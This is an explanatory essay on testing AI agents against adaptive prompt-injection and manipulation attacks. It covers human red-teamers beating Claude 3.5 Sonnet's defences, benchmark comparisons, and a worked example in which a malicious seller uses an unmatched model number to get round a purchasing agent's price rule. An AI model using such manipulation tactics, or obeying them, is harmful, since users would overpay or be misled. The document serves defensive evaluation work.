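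Tests should include human attackers because people can still find attacks that automated searches miss. In the same study, staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks against a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while their best new one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. CAISI later helped analyse a public competition in which people attacked 13 leading models. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers how the defences work and encourage researchers to try to break their own defences.

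Finally, an agent that refuses everything may pass every attack test, so *AgentSecBench* (2026) also scores agents on harmless tasks. Andam and colleagues' robot tests show how much ordinary and worst-case scores can differ. On a running robot, the defence with the highest ordinary score, 5,666, fell to −89 under its worst attack. Their own defence scored 4,781 normally and 4,111 at worst. On a hopping robot, their defence had the best worst-case score of the six defences but the lowest ordinary score. *MetaPI* found no existing defence against prompt injection that was both highly secure and highly useful under adaptive attack.

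### Testing a purchasing agent

Suppose a developer wants to test an agent that buys running shoes. All the numbers here are invented. An honest seller charges $100, and harm is the amount above $100 that the user pays for the same pair. The attacker is a seller that tries to maximize profit. It controls its own listing and messages, sees what the agent writes and buys, and can practise on up to 10,000 purchases before the developer blocks it.

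The agent does well against known tricks. Its users lose an average of $0.50 per order to the 50 tricks in the library and $1 to 20 held-out tricks. The developer then freezes the agent and runs 12 searches for a better attack, using three algorithms with four starting points each. In 300 new orders per attack, users lose an average of:

$17, $15, $13, $6, $3, $2, $2, $1, $1, $0, $0 and $0.

The mean is $5 and the median is $2, but the worst quarter of the attackers average $15. If each practice purchase costs the seller 10 cents, a search costs $1,000, which the seller earns back after 59 orders with the best attack.

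The developer retrains the agent on the three worst attacks. Those attacks now cost users only about $1, but 12 new searches produce losses of $16, $2, $1, $1 and eight zeros. The average loss over the worst quarter of searches has fallen from $15 to about $6, although the worst loss has hardly changed. Only one search found a serious attack this time, compared with three before, so serious attacks may have become harder to find. But that difference could easily be chance, and a seller can keep searching.

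Next, the developer adds a rule in ordinary code that stops the agent from paying over 5% more than the lowest price for the same model elsewhere. New attackers learn to charge just under the limit. The developer also invites five skilled people to manipulate the agent and tells them about the rule. One charges $119 and lists the shoes under a model number that no other seller uses, so the agent finds no price to compare.

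The automated attackers missed this because the test software let them change only the description and price, while real sellers can also choose the model number. The developer corrects the software, makes the agent ask the user when it finds no comparison, and repeats the attacks. The table shows the average loss to the most damaging attacker.

| Version of the agent | 100 practice purchases | 1,000 practice purchases | 10,000 practice purchases | Skilled people | Honest orders completed without asking the user |
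|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2 | $9 | $17 | Not tested | 96% |
| Retrained | $1 | $3 | $16 | Not tested | 95% |
| With price rule | $1 | $3 | $5 | $19 | 94% |
| With price rule and questions | $1 | $3 | $4 | $4 | 87% |

If the losses on individual orders have a standard deviation of $20, the average over 300 orders has a margin of error of about $2.30, so the difference between $17 and $16 could easily be chance. The retrained agent seems to resist sellers with 1,000 practice purchases better than the original does, and a test at only that budget would have made the retraining look successful.

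The final version protects users best but interrupts them more often. The developer can now claim that sellers with 10,000 practice purchases and five skilled people raised the average price by no more than about 5%. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific claims like this because other people can test them.

### Cost, comparisons and unlimited attackers

Optimized attacks can take a lot of money or computing time. At 10 cents per purchase, the 12 searches in the example would cost $12,000 for each version of the agent. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours to test six defences in each simulated environment, or nearly 1,400 per defence. But a tester can often stop early, because an agent that falls to a cheap attack already needs repair, and only those that survive need the full test. Irarrázaval's public challenge cost just over $500 in model fees and also got the assistant's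 email account suspended.

Comparing results between papers is harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions based on attack success rates compare things that aren't alike or rely on poor measurements. For example, the attack budget in *AttriGuard* (2026) is 200 tries per test case, while Jain and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds. A defence with a 10% attack success rate in one test therefore isn't necessarily worse than one with a 5% rate in the other.

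*AgentSecBench* makes comparisons fairer by giving every defence the same tasks and the same attack budget. But identical attacks can favour a defence they happen to work poorly against, as the 432 settings showed. It is fairer to search for attacks on each defence with the same algorithms, range of settings and number of runs, and let the resulting attacks differ. A developer who mainly wants to know how safe one agent is should also tailor the attacks to it, even though this makes the result harder to compare.

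Testing cannot show that an agent would withstand an unlimited attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept this and say that the most an evaluator can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. They also object to small attack budgets, as do Athalye and colleagues, who argue that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing when attackers can copy the classifier and work on it on their own computers. But a purchasing agent runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can limit how much attackers practise, so a budget can describe a real constraint.

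The limit has to be one the developer actually enforces, since sellers may open several accounts or practise on a similar agent. If sellers exceed the largest budget tested, the developer can still reduce the damage with spending caps and refunds. Willison advises against using agents where a successful injection could cause irreversible harm, even though he thinks recent training has made such attacks much harder.

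### When a fixed library may be enough

A fixed library is enough to test resistance to adaptive manipulators if it contains everything an attacker could do. For example, if sellers can choose only from 100 prices and 10 delivery dates, there are 1,000 possible offers, and the developer can test them all. This soon becomes impractical in longer negotiations, because two rounds allow a million sequences of offers and three allow a billion.

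A library may also be enough if attackers can't practise on the agent. A company might use an agent once a year to sort sealed bids from suppliers, who never see its reasoning or learn why they lost. The suppliers would have to guess what works, and a broad library with some held-out attacks imitates that reasonably well. But they must also be unable to practise on anything similar. CAISI's testers developed their new attacks on Claude in one simulated environment, and the attacks also worked in three others. If suppliers can rent the model the agent runs on, they may be able to prepare an attack without using the agent.

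Some attackers don't tailor their attacks. A scammer may send the same message to thousands of agents, and a developer can use an up-to-date library of scams to measure how well an agent handles them. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tested. A library may also be enough for an agent that only suggests three pairs of shoes and leaves the purchase to the user, since a bad suggestion does little harm if the user checks it.
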